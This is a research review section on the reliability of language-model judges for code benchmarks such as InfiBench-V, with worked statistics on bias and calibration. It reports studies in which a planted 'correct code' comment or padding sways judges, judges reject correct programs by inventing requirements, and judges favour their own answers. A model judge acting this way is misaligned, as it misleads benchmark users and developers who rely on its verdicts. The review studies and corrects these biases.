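### Cost and limits of the remedies

Randomising which answer comes first requires no extra judging runs. Over many pairs, it keeps a judge's preference for one position from favouring one model, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

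Judging every pair in both orders shows which verdicts flip but doubles the number of calls. Zheng and colleagues count a flipped pair as a tie, which makes sense when the two answers may be equally good. Soumik tested this rule on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the chat questions Zheng and colleagues used, where people could also vote for a tie. The rule raised five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

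The loss comes largely from the scoring. When swapping the answers flips a judge's choice, the judge has picked the right answer in one of the two orders, but the tie rule counts the pair as completely wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* avoids this in its averages by counting flipped pairs as half right. GPT-4o lost the most, falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. If it was originally right on half of the pairs that flipped, it flipped on about 22% of all pairs, despite its near-zero bias on identical answers.

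A better prompt can prevent some flips. When Soumik added step-by-step reasoning and a rubric to both calls, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with the same method, and the two calls cost about a tenth of a cent per pair. In the 2023 test, adding three example judgments to the prompt raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that were stable from 65.0% to 77.5%. However, the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues caution that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy.

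Shuffling the order of a rubric's score options improves judges' agreement with human ratings much more than repeating the same prompt. Xu and colleagues found that three different orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%, while ten runs with the same order gave only 8%. The repeated runs helped so little because the judges ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same scores each time. Shuffling mainly helped judges with a strong order bias. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but giving them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

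Using several judge models costs as much as all of their calls combined, and it can cancel opposite biases, like those of the two Qwen judges. If three judges each independently make mistakes on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on 10.4%. But models often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them share. Soumik cites Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of different models were more reliable, and Ma and colleagues, who found that systems in which several models judge together can amplify some biases.

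## Effects of length, style and authorship

A program's comments, its variable names and the model that wrote it can all affect a judge's score, even though none of them determines whether the program works. The effect of length is harder to assess because a longer answer is sometimes better.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores is not necessarily biased. In an answer to the Terminal question, extra sentences explaining why the errors continued after the user deleted the file would deserve more points, but the same number of words about hidden characters would not.

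InfiBench-V's completeness criterion favours long answers by design, because extra material can raise the score but never lower it. This encourages guessing. Suppose the only required point is the cause of an error, and five possible causes have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. An answer that names only the most likely cause would earn 20 of the 50 completeness points on average, while one that names all five would earn 40.

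The correctness score may not offset this gain, even though at least four of the five guesses are wrong, because an answer that calls each one only a possible cause contains no false statements. In the Terminal case, GPT-4o gave full marks for correctness to an answer with several such suggestions.

### Matching answers by length

One way to test for length bias is to control the lengths of the answers. Besides padding short answers until the lengths matched, Zou and colleagues defined a measure that works on unedited pairs:

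LB = A(longer answer is better) − A(shorter answer is better)

Here A is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs where people prefer the longer answer, but only 50% of pairs where they prefer the shorter one, has a length bias of 30 points. A negative value means the judge favours short answers.

Test builders can also choose pairs in which length and correctness conflict. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct reasoning with long incorrect reasoning, and long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning. A judge that always picks the longer text would get every pair of the first kind wrong and all of the second kind right. In the hardest cases, the correct answer is a bare result and the wrong one is a detailed, persuasive argument.

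To separate the effects of filler and substance, Soumik paired complete answers with edited versions that were either padded with filler or truncated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model preferred the padded answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the version without filler (−0.12). All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00, so GPT-4o and Claude could reward completeness without rewarding padding.

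### Regressing scores on length

The other standard test uses regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced this test in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

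Dubois and colleagues estimated the probability of a win as

P(win) = logistic(q + φ · tanh(d / s) + t),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The term q represents the difference in quality between the two models, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The length difference is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and calculate the probability again.

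Suppose q is −0.2, t is 0 and φ is 1, and the model's answers are 0.87 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.7, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.5), or 62%. Without the length term, the win rate is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model's lead came entirely from length.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted for concise or detailed answers, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better answer, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

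A developer could exploit a simple regression on length by cutting answers short whenever a model did badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length coefficient φ to prevent this.

A more basic problem is that the regression treats every benefit of length as unwanted. If a model's long answers win because they explain more, the correction removes that advantage too. For code answers, it would be better to include human grades in the regression:

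judge's score = a + b × human grade + c × length

A positive c would mean that the judge scores longer answers higher than equally good shorter ones. This interpretation holds only if the human graders are not biased towards length themselves.

### Newer measurements of length bias

Early evidence of length bias in judging code was informal. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), Raju, Jain and colleagues observed that GPT-4o seemed to prefer detailed explanations even when a less wordy answer had better code. Some models with good chat skills therefore won more often than models with higher coding scores. The team gave no figures for the effect, but added an instruction to focus on correctness, not style.

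More recent results differ on how large the problem is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the largest length bias it measured was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. However, the test used one pairwise prompt and the general chat questions of MT-Bench, and the paper warns against applying the result to other tasks.

Results on programming chats are less reassuring. Mittal and colleagues, whose judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found that the judges gave more weight to long explanations than developers did. The developers tended to prefer shorter explanations, though they might sometimes choose a short answer that leaves out something important. This finding is the most relevant of these results to InfiBench-V because it concerns real questions about code.

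Judges' apparent preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that split a model's win rate into a part independent of length and a part that reflects the amount of information in the answer, and that attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the information they added. This is consistent with the informativeness bias of multimodal judges, which remained when the answers were equally long.

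### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' verdicts change when a program is altered in ways that don't affect what it does. For each of five programming languages, the researchers chose 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one faulty human-written program, and removed all comments. Six judges received the problem and the program without a reference answer, and reasoned before deciding whether the program was correct.

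The team then made six kinds of change:

- a comment saying "correct code"
- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the program
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe the wrong task
- random 24-letter names in place of the original variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses.

The table shows how often two of the judges accepted correct and faulty Python programs.

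| Change | GPT-4o, correct / faulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct / faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 64.2% / 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 82.8% / 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% / 39.2% | 63.2% / 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% / 29.0% | 53.2% / 13.2% |
| Wrong task | 60.5% / 17.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% |
| Random names | 87.3% / 44.6% | 73.0% / 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% / 32.8% | 60.7% / 19.8% |

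The "correct code" comment made both judges more lenient with correct and faulty programs alike. Llama 3.1 70B and 8B were even more susceptible, with average shifts of about 25 and 29 points across languages. The comments about the wrong task made judges stricter.

These shifts don't always lower a judge's overall accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too strict without the "correct code" comment, so adding it raised the judge's average accuracy on correct and faulty programs from 72.5% to 74.1%. The greater risk is an unfair comparison between models with different habits. Suppose two models each write correct Python programs 60% of the time, and only one adds the comment. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would accept 66% of the plain programs and 75% of the commented ones.

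The comments describing the wrong task also had a large effect, averaging 15.3 points across all judges and languages, but they are the least convincing example of bias. A false comment is a defect because it can mislead the next programmer, and a judge might reasonably take it as evidence that the author misunderstood the problem. The random names are clearer evidence of bias, because they make a program harder for people to read but made the judges more likely to accept it.

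One unused function had no consistent effect, but several did. The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs.

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs five to six times as long, and Gemini accepted more than half of the faulty ones. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that length may not be the only cause. The functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so they may also have made the programs look more competent.

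This result weakens one argument for pointwise judging. Crupi and colleagues had judges assess each function separately, partly to limit length bias, because the judge would have no shorter answer to compare it with. Gemini also judged one program at a time, but was still more lenient with longer ones.

When Gemini was prompted to write test cases before giving its verdict, the average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on faulty ones. But its accuracy on the original programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Moon and colleagues didn't test judges with reference answers. Such answers might reduce these effects in InfiBench-V.

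### Judges that reject correct code

Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that judges often rejected code that met its requirements. The study used more than 700 tasks from three programming benchmarks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Five judges had to decide from the task description whether each program was correct. The three prompts asked for a verdict alone, a verdict followed by an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and, if needed, a corrected program.

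The table shows how often the judges rejected correct programs from one of the benchmarks, HumanEval.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

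GPT-4o's rate of wrongly rejecting correct programs nearly tripled with the longest prompt. On MBPP, another of the benchmarks, it rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. GPT-4o also accepted fewer faulty programs, but it had accepted very few to begin with. On MBPP, the prompt eliminated almost all of the 19 wrong acceptances but added 267 wrong rejections.

GPT-4o probably rejected more programs because the request for faults and fixes suggested that something was wrong. Writing the explanations can't have caused the rejections, since the explanations came after the verdicts. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the judge rejected the program. InfiBench-V's prompt asks GPT-4o to justify every score before giving it, so the same increase may not occur there.

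Jin and Chen also classified the judges' reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as the first or last item in a list, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style and speed were rare. A few rejections may have been reasonable, because short task descriptions can leave details open, but that could hardly explain why the rejection rate depends so much on the prompt.

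These results seem to conflict with those of Crupi and colleagues, whose GPT-4 Turbo judge accepted half of the faulty Java functions. The type of fault may explain part of the difference, because many of Jin and Chen's faulty programs contained deliberately inserted bugs, which are easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The prompts and judges also differed. A judge can therefore be too lenient on one task and too strict on another, and subtracting a fixed number of points from every score wouldn't correct both errors.

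### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference means a judge scores its own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers cannot by itself establish this bias, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate deserved from undeserved votes with this formula:

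bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − e)

Here w is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge votes for its own answer in a share e of those pairs and in a share u of the others. If w is 70%, e is 90% and u is 40%, the judge votes for its own answer in 75% of all pairs, only 5 points more than the share in which that answer is better. Those 5 points are the difference between the 12% of pairs in which it wrongly votes for its own answer and the 7% in which it wrongly votes against it.

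Shah and colleagues had six models answer StackEval's programming questions and grade all the answers. To control for differences in quality, they compared the score each model gave its own answers with the other judges' average score for the same answers. They then used a statistical test to calculate the probability of an advantage at least that large if the judge had no self-preference.

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference and reasoning |
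|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.039 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.048 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.198 | 0.251 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.218 | 0.326 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.224 | 0.156 |

Only Llama and Mistral had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Both were just below it, and both came from judging without a reference. Even these two results are weak, because six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when there is no effect. With a reference and reasoning, none of the six results was significant. Shah and colleagues suggest that the reference may eliminate self-preference by giving the judge an objective standard.

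That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The paper doesn't report how large the differences are, and a test can miss a small effect. Without self-preference, about half of the values should be above 0.5, but all 12 are below 0.33. General leniency can't explain this, because six judges can't all be more lenient than the average of the others. The results are not independent, since the judges graded the same answers, but they suggest a small self-preference, which the reference may reduce but not remove.

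### A control for difficult questions

A judge that failed to solve a problem can also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues had the judge compare its own wrong answer with a better answer from another model, then repeated the comparison with a third model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. If the judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35% of the time, only the difference of 5 points can be self-preference.

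The team reproduced four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference those studies measured remained. The table shows results for some of the judges on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks where tests determined which programs were wrong.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong program | Difference from other models' wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
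| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | +1.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | +8.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | +9.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | +10.3 points |

Qwen2.5-3B looked the most biased before the control but showed no self-preference after it. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates before the control but the largest remaining preference. After the control, 7 of the 11 judges still favoured their own wrong programs by a statistically significant amount, though the effect is much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

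The control is imperfect because the third model's program, though it also failed, may have been more obviously wrong than the judge's. When the team chose programs from models of similar ability instead, they got similar results. They did not test judges from 2026 on code. Newer models might also show self-preference, since the larger judges in the table tended to show more of it than the smaller ones.

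Even a 10-point self-preference has a limited effect on a leaderboard, because it applies only when the judge's own answer is worse. If that happens on 20% of questions, the judge's overall win rate rises by 2 points.

### GPT-4o's roles in InfiBench-V

GPT-4o helped select InfiBench-V's questions and grade the answers, and it also finished first with 79.9 points. VisCodex-33B, the larger of the models that Jiang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, came second with 78.6.

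GPT-4o also helped create VisCodex's training data. It rewrote 59,000 Stack Overflow answers to make them clearer and more concise, designed 200,000 web pages and rewrote 46,000 chart programs. These make up about half of the 598,000 training examples. VisCodex may therefore have learned to write answers in a style that GPT-4o favours.

A small bias could change the ranking. If the GPT-4o judge determined 30% of the total score (the paper doesn't give the actual share), an undeserved advantage of 4.3 points out of 100 on that part would account for GPT-4o's entire 1.3-point lead. But if the judge also favoured VisCodex's style, the true lead could be larger. VisCodex-33B was also only 1.3 points ahead of InternVL3-78B.

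There is also evidence against a large bias. GPT-4o judged with a reference answer, and the judges in StackEval showed no significant self-preference when they had one. GPT-4o and VisCodex also did well on MMCode, where tests determine the score. GPT-4o solved 17.0% of the problems and VisCodex-33B solved 15.6%, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model of the same size and family as VisCodex-33B. VisCodex's improvement therefore can't be only a matter of style.

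These overlapping roles are a good reason to check the scores, but they don't prove bias. The published comparison with three students can't show whether GPT-4o favours its own answers, because the 500 answers the students marked included none from GPT-4o. They did include answers from both VisCodex models and two Qwen models. If GPT-4o scored VisCodex higher than Qwen on answers the students considered equally good, that would be evidence that it favours models trained on its writing.

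## How to check a judge and correct its scores

A benchmark's builders can have people grade a sample of the answers the judge scored, then use those grades to measure the judge's errors and correct its scores. Researchers call this calibration, but they use the word in two senses.

### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration can mean that a judge uses the score scale the same way human graders do. If human graders give an average of 62 to the answers that a judge scores at 70, the judge is eight points too generous in that part of the scale.

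Calibration can also refer to the confidence of judges that give a probability that an answer is correct. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated judge rates at 0.8 should be correct (Afrin and Shihab, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, 2026). Many judges are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-0528 mostly gave confidence levels of 90% to 100% but were much less accurate. GPT-4o's calibration error, a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 39 to 47 percentage points in three set-ups.

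A judge's confidence can be calibrated even when its scores are not. For example, it might score every answer ten points too high, yet correctly pick the better of two answers 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Reliable confidence helps people decide which verdicts to check, but a leaderboard depends on the score scale.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

A calibration check for a benchmark like InfiBench-V could have five steps:

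1. Divide the answers into groups by candidate model and question type, and draw answers at random from each group.
2. Have two people grade every answer independently. They should see the question, screenshot, reference answer and rubric, but not the model's name or the judge's score. If the answer contains code, they should run it where possible.
3. Measure how well the two people agree, for example with Cohen's kappa. Only then should they discuss their disagreements, with a third person settling the rest. The final grade is the trusted label.
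4. Compare the judge with the trusted labels separately for each model and question type, and record whether its errors are too generous or too strict.
5. Correct the scores, and report how uncertain the correction is.

If the sample that people grade doesn't have the same mix of questions as the benchmark, each group's results should be weighted by its share of the benchmark. InfiBench-V has 100 front-end questions and 11 on IT operations. If people grade ten answers from each group, the judge's average error on the front-end questions should count about nine times as much as its average error on the IT operations questions.

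Correcting a judge's scores requires knowing how many of its errors were wrong acceptances and how many were wrong rejections. An overall agreement rate, such as the 86.07% published for InfiBench-V, doesn't separate the two.

### Whether a judge falls within the range of human disagreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judge models disagree with people more than people disagree with one another. Three experts compared each of 1,994 model answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 judge models did the same. The questions were about documents, some of them technical, and included no coding tasks.

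A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges did. The team then calculated

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people.

Twenty-three judges had a z between −1 and 1, which counts as human-like, and another four had a z above 1, which the team calls super-consistent. The average kappa between people was 0.801. The kappa between each judge and people was 0.792 for GPT-4.1, 0.768 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the super-consistent judges.

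The second step detects constant errors, which correlation does not detect. In an example from the paper, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45 and a z of −15.2.

The z-score is useful but rough. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three agreement scores. The test also gets easier to pass when agreement varies more between pairs of experts, because a larger standard deviation widens the accepted range.

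Han and colleagues leave open whether a super-consistent judge is more reliable or oversimplifies. An excellent judge would be expected to have a high z, since a judge without random errors agrees with each person more often than people agree with each other. A judge can be within the human range on average and still favour one candidate model, so the comparison by model remains necessary.

### Correcting a pass rate

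When a judge accepts or rejects each answer, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If t is the true share of right answers, the judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones:

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with t gives

observed rate = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

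and solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction can reverse a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 72% |
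| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.45 / 0.65 = 69% | 0.32 / 0.55 = 58% |

Model B looked better because the judge accepted 40% of its wrong answers but 25% of model A's. This could happen if model B's wrong answers come with more persuasive explanations.

The corrected rates are uncertain because the error rates come from a small sample. If n is the number of answers the judge graded, and people labelled a separate set of m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers, the standard error is approximately

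√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1),

where p is the observed rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. With 1,000 graded answers per model and 50 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 5.8 points for model A and 6.7 for model B. Model A's lead is then 11 points, with a 95% margin of 17, so the reversal could be due to chance. It would take about 330 labels per model to rule that out. InfiBench-V has only 322 questions, so people might as well grade every answer.

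The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a low J magnifies errors. GPT-4 Turbo's J was 0.22 on the Java functions in Crupi and colleagues' study, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate would become 4.5 points in the corrected rate.

### Getting more from the same labels

With a mediocre judge, this formula can be less accurate than ignoring the judge. If people grade 100 randomly chosen answers from model A and report the share that are right, the standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a general condition for the correction to be more accurate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met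 the general condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

A better use of 100 labels is to sample by the judge's verdict. People could grade 50 of the answers that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. For model A, about 89% of the accepted answers and 23% of the rejected ones would be right. The judge accepted 70% overall, so the estimate is

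0.70 × 89% + 0.30 × 23% = 69%.

Its standard error is about 3.7 points, the smallest of the three. But such a sample contains too many rejected answers, so without weighting the answers, the calculated sensitivity would be about 0.80 instead of 0.90.

The error-rate formula is more useful when labels already exist for a different set of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it works even if the two sets have different shares of right answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Subtracting the judge's average error would not work, because that error changes with the share of right answers. A judge with model A's error rates overrates a model by 7.5 points if half of the model's answers are right, but underrates it by 6.5 points if 90% are right.

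The same method works for scales with more than two values. StackEval's scale from 0 to 3 would need a four-by-four table showing how often the judge gives each score to answers that deserve a 0, 1, 2 or 3. That table contains 12 independent error rates, so estimating it takes many more labels, especially for rare scores.

### Correcting an average score

For scores from 0 to 100, prediction-powered inference offers a simpler correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions and a few reliable measurements. Here, the judge's scores are the predictions and the human grades are the measurements:

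corrected mean = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human grade − judge's score) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge gives a model an average score of 74.0 on 1,000 answers. People grade 100 of these answers, chosen at random, and their grades average 6.0 points below the judge's on the same answers. The corrected average is 74.0 − 6.0 = 68.0.

The standard error is approximately

√(s_J² / N + s_G² / n),

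where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, s_G is the standard deviation of the gap between human and judge, N is the number of answers and n is the number of labels. If s_J is 20 and s_G is 12, the standard error is √(400/1,000 + 144/100) = 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 65.3 to 70.7. If the human grades have a standard deviation of 22, using the 100 human grades alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

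Precision depends on how much the gap varies, not on its size. A judge that always scores exactly 6 points too high is easy to correct. If the gap's standard deviation were 25 instead of 12, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and using the judge would give a less precise result than ignoring it.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

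corrected mean = human mean on labelled answers + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean on labelled answers)

If people give the labelled answers an average of 69 and the judge gives them 75, a weight of 1 gives 69 + (74 − 75) = 68, the same as before. A weight of 0 gives 69, the human average. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. In the example with the inconsistent judge, that weight is about 0.3 and the standard error is 2.1 points, slightly smaller than with human grades alone.

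PPI++ also works for pass rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the error-rate formula and finds that PPI++ has the largest advantage when the judge is close to guessing.

### When corrections fail

Each correction depends on the labelled answers being similar to the others in a particular way:

| Correction | What must be the same | Typical failure |
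|---|---|---|
| Error-rate formula | How often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | One model's mistakes are harder to spot |
| Sampling by verdict | How often accepted and rejected answers are right | The labels come from a stronger or weaker model |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human and judge | People graded only suspicious cases |

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the predictions must not come from a model trained on the same labels. Otherwise the errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. Adjusting a judge's prompt on the labelled answers, as Van Mullem and colleagues did, can have the same effect.

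Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates for another model is particularly risky. Applying the judge's error rates for model A to model B would give B a corrected rate of 0.47 / 0.65 = 72%. Model B would still seem to be ahead, and the correction would hide the problem it was meant to solve.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has known correct answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

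| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error-rate formula, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error-rate formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared error rates made the estimate much worse, and its 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4 excluded the true value. Separate error rates gave an estimate near zero, but its interval of −63.5 to +52.8 was too wide to be useful. PPI++ had the right sign but overestimated Gemma's lead. The main cause was that the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

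Fiedler therefore recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. This doesn't catch every failure. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead even though the models were practically equal.

A judge's accuracy can vary with the model that wrote the answer, which is a serious concern for code. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more accurately than its own. It is therefore safer to collect separate labels for each candidate model and use PPI++ as the default correction method. When J is close to zero, human grades alone are easier to defend. A benchmark should publish the uncorrected scores, the number of labels, the judge's error rates for each model and the confidence intervals, so that readers can see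 how much of a ranking depends on the correction.

### Translating individual scores

A six-point correction to a model's average may be wrong for individual answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) corrects individual scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. Suppose people give average grades of 55, 66, 62 and 85 to equally large groups of answers that the judge scored at 60, 70, 80 and 90. The human grades fall from 66 to 62 between the second and third groups, so the method replaces both with their average, 64. A judge's score of 60 becomes 55, 70 and 80 both become 64, and 90 becomes 85.

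The curve can also account for an answer's length, which improved the rankings in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment. This makes sense if the judge gives long answers too many points.

A curve that translates a judge's scores into human grades for one model's answers may not suit another's. To check this, people grade a small sample from the new model, and the team tests whether the average difference between their grades and the translated scores is zero. If it isn't, they fit a new curve or don't publish an absolute score for that model. Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts with five systems. The curve worked for three of the four new systems. For the fourth, which deliberately gave unhelpful answers, the translated scores were 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly.

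The trusted labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheaper judge can imitate GPT-5 but doesn't show whether it can imitate people. The average difference can also be zero when errors cancel, for example if weak answers get too many points and strong ones too few. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing separate parts of the scale to detect this.

### Correcting a judge's confidence

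Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct overconfidence. It converts a probability to log-odds, divides the log-odds by a number T and converts the result back. With T = 2, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. T is estimated from labelled answers.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections still work on a new type of task. They used eight types, including mathematics, summaries and short Python programs. The main judges were eight small open models, such as Phi-3-mini and OLMo-2-7B. A related method called Platt scaling, fitted on one type of task and applied to another, made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new task made them worse in 9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling from another task made the probabilities worse on average, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task improved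 them every time. Each test used only 24 answers, so the individual results are imprecise, but they suggest that a few labels from the new task are more useful than a correction fitted on a different one.

Correcting a judge's confidence doesn't make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order. It can also lead to worse decisions if the acceptance threshold stays the same. When one team kept a threshold of 0.5 after Platt scaling, the share of answers above it fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose by almost half.

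### Judges that decline to rule

A judge with reliable confidence can pass difficult cases to people or a more expensive model, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) recommends. A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it has no evidence for one. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) built such a judge from three agents, all running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. The first assesses a program, the second turns the assessment into claims, and the third checks the claims without seeing the assessment. The judge does this for both programs in a pair and picks the one with more confirmed claims.

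The method often fails because the second agent raises the same questions about both programs, so the answers can't distinguish the programs. Aly and colleagues added a rule that the judge gives no verdict in such cases. The rule needs no human labels and applies before the third agent starts. The table shows the results on pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*.

| Judge | Pairs with a verdict | Accuracy on those pairs |
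|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 100% | 20.7% |
| Three agents, allowed to decline | 50.6% | 36.9% |
| One model asked directly | 100% | 73.4% |

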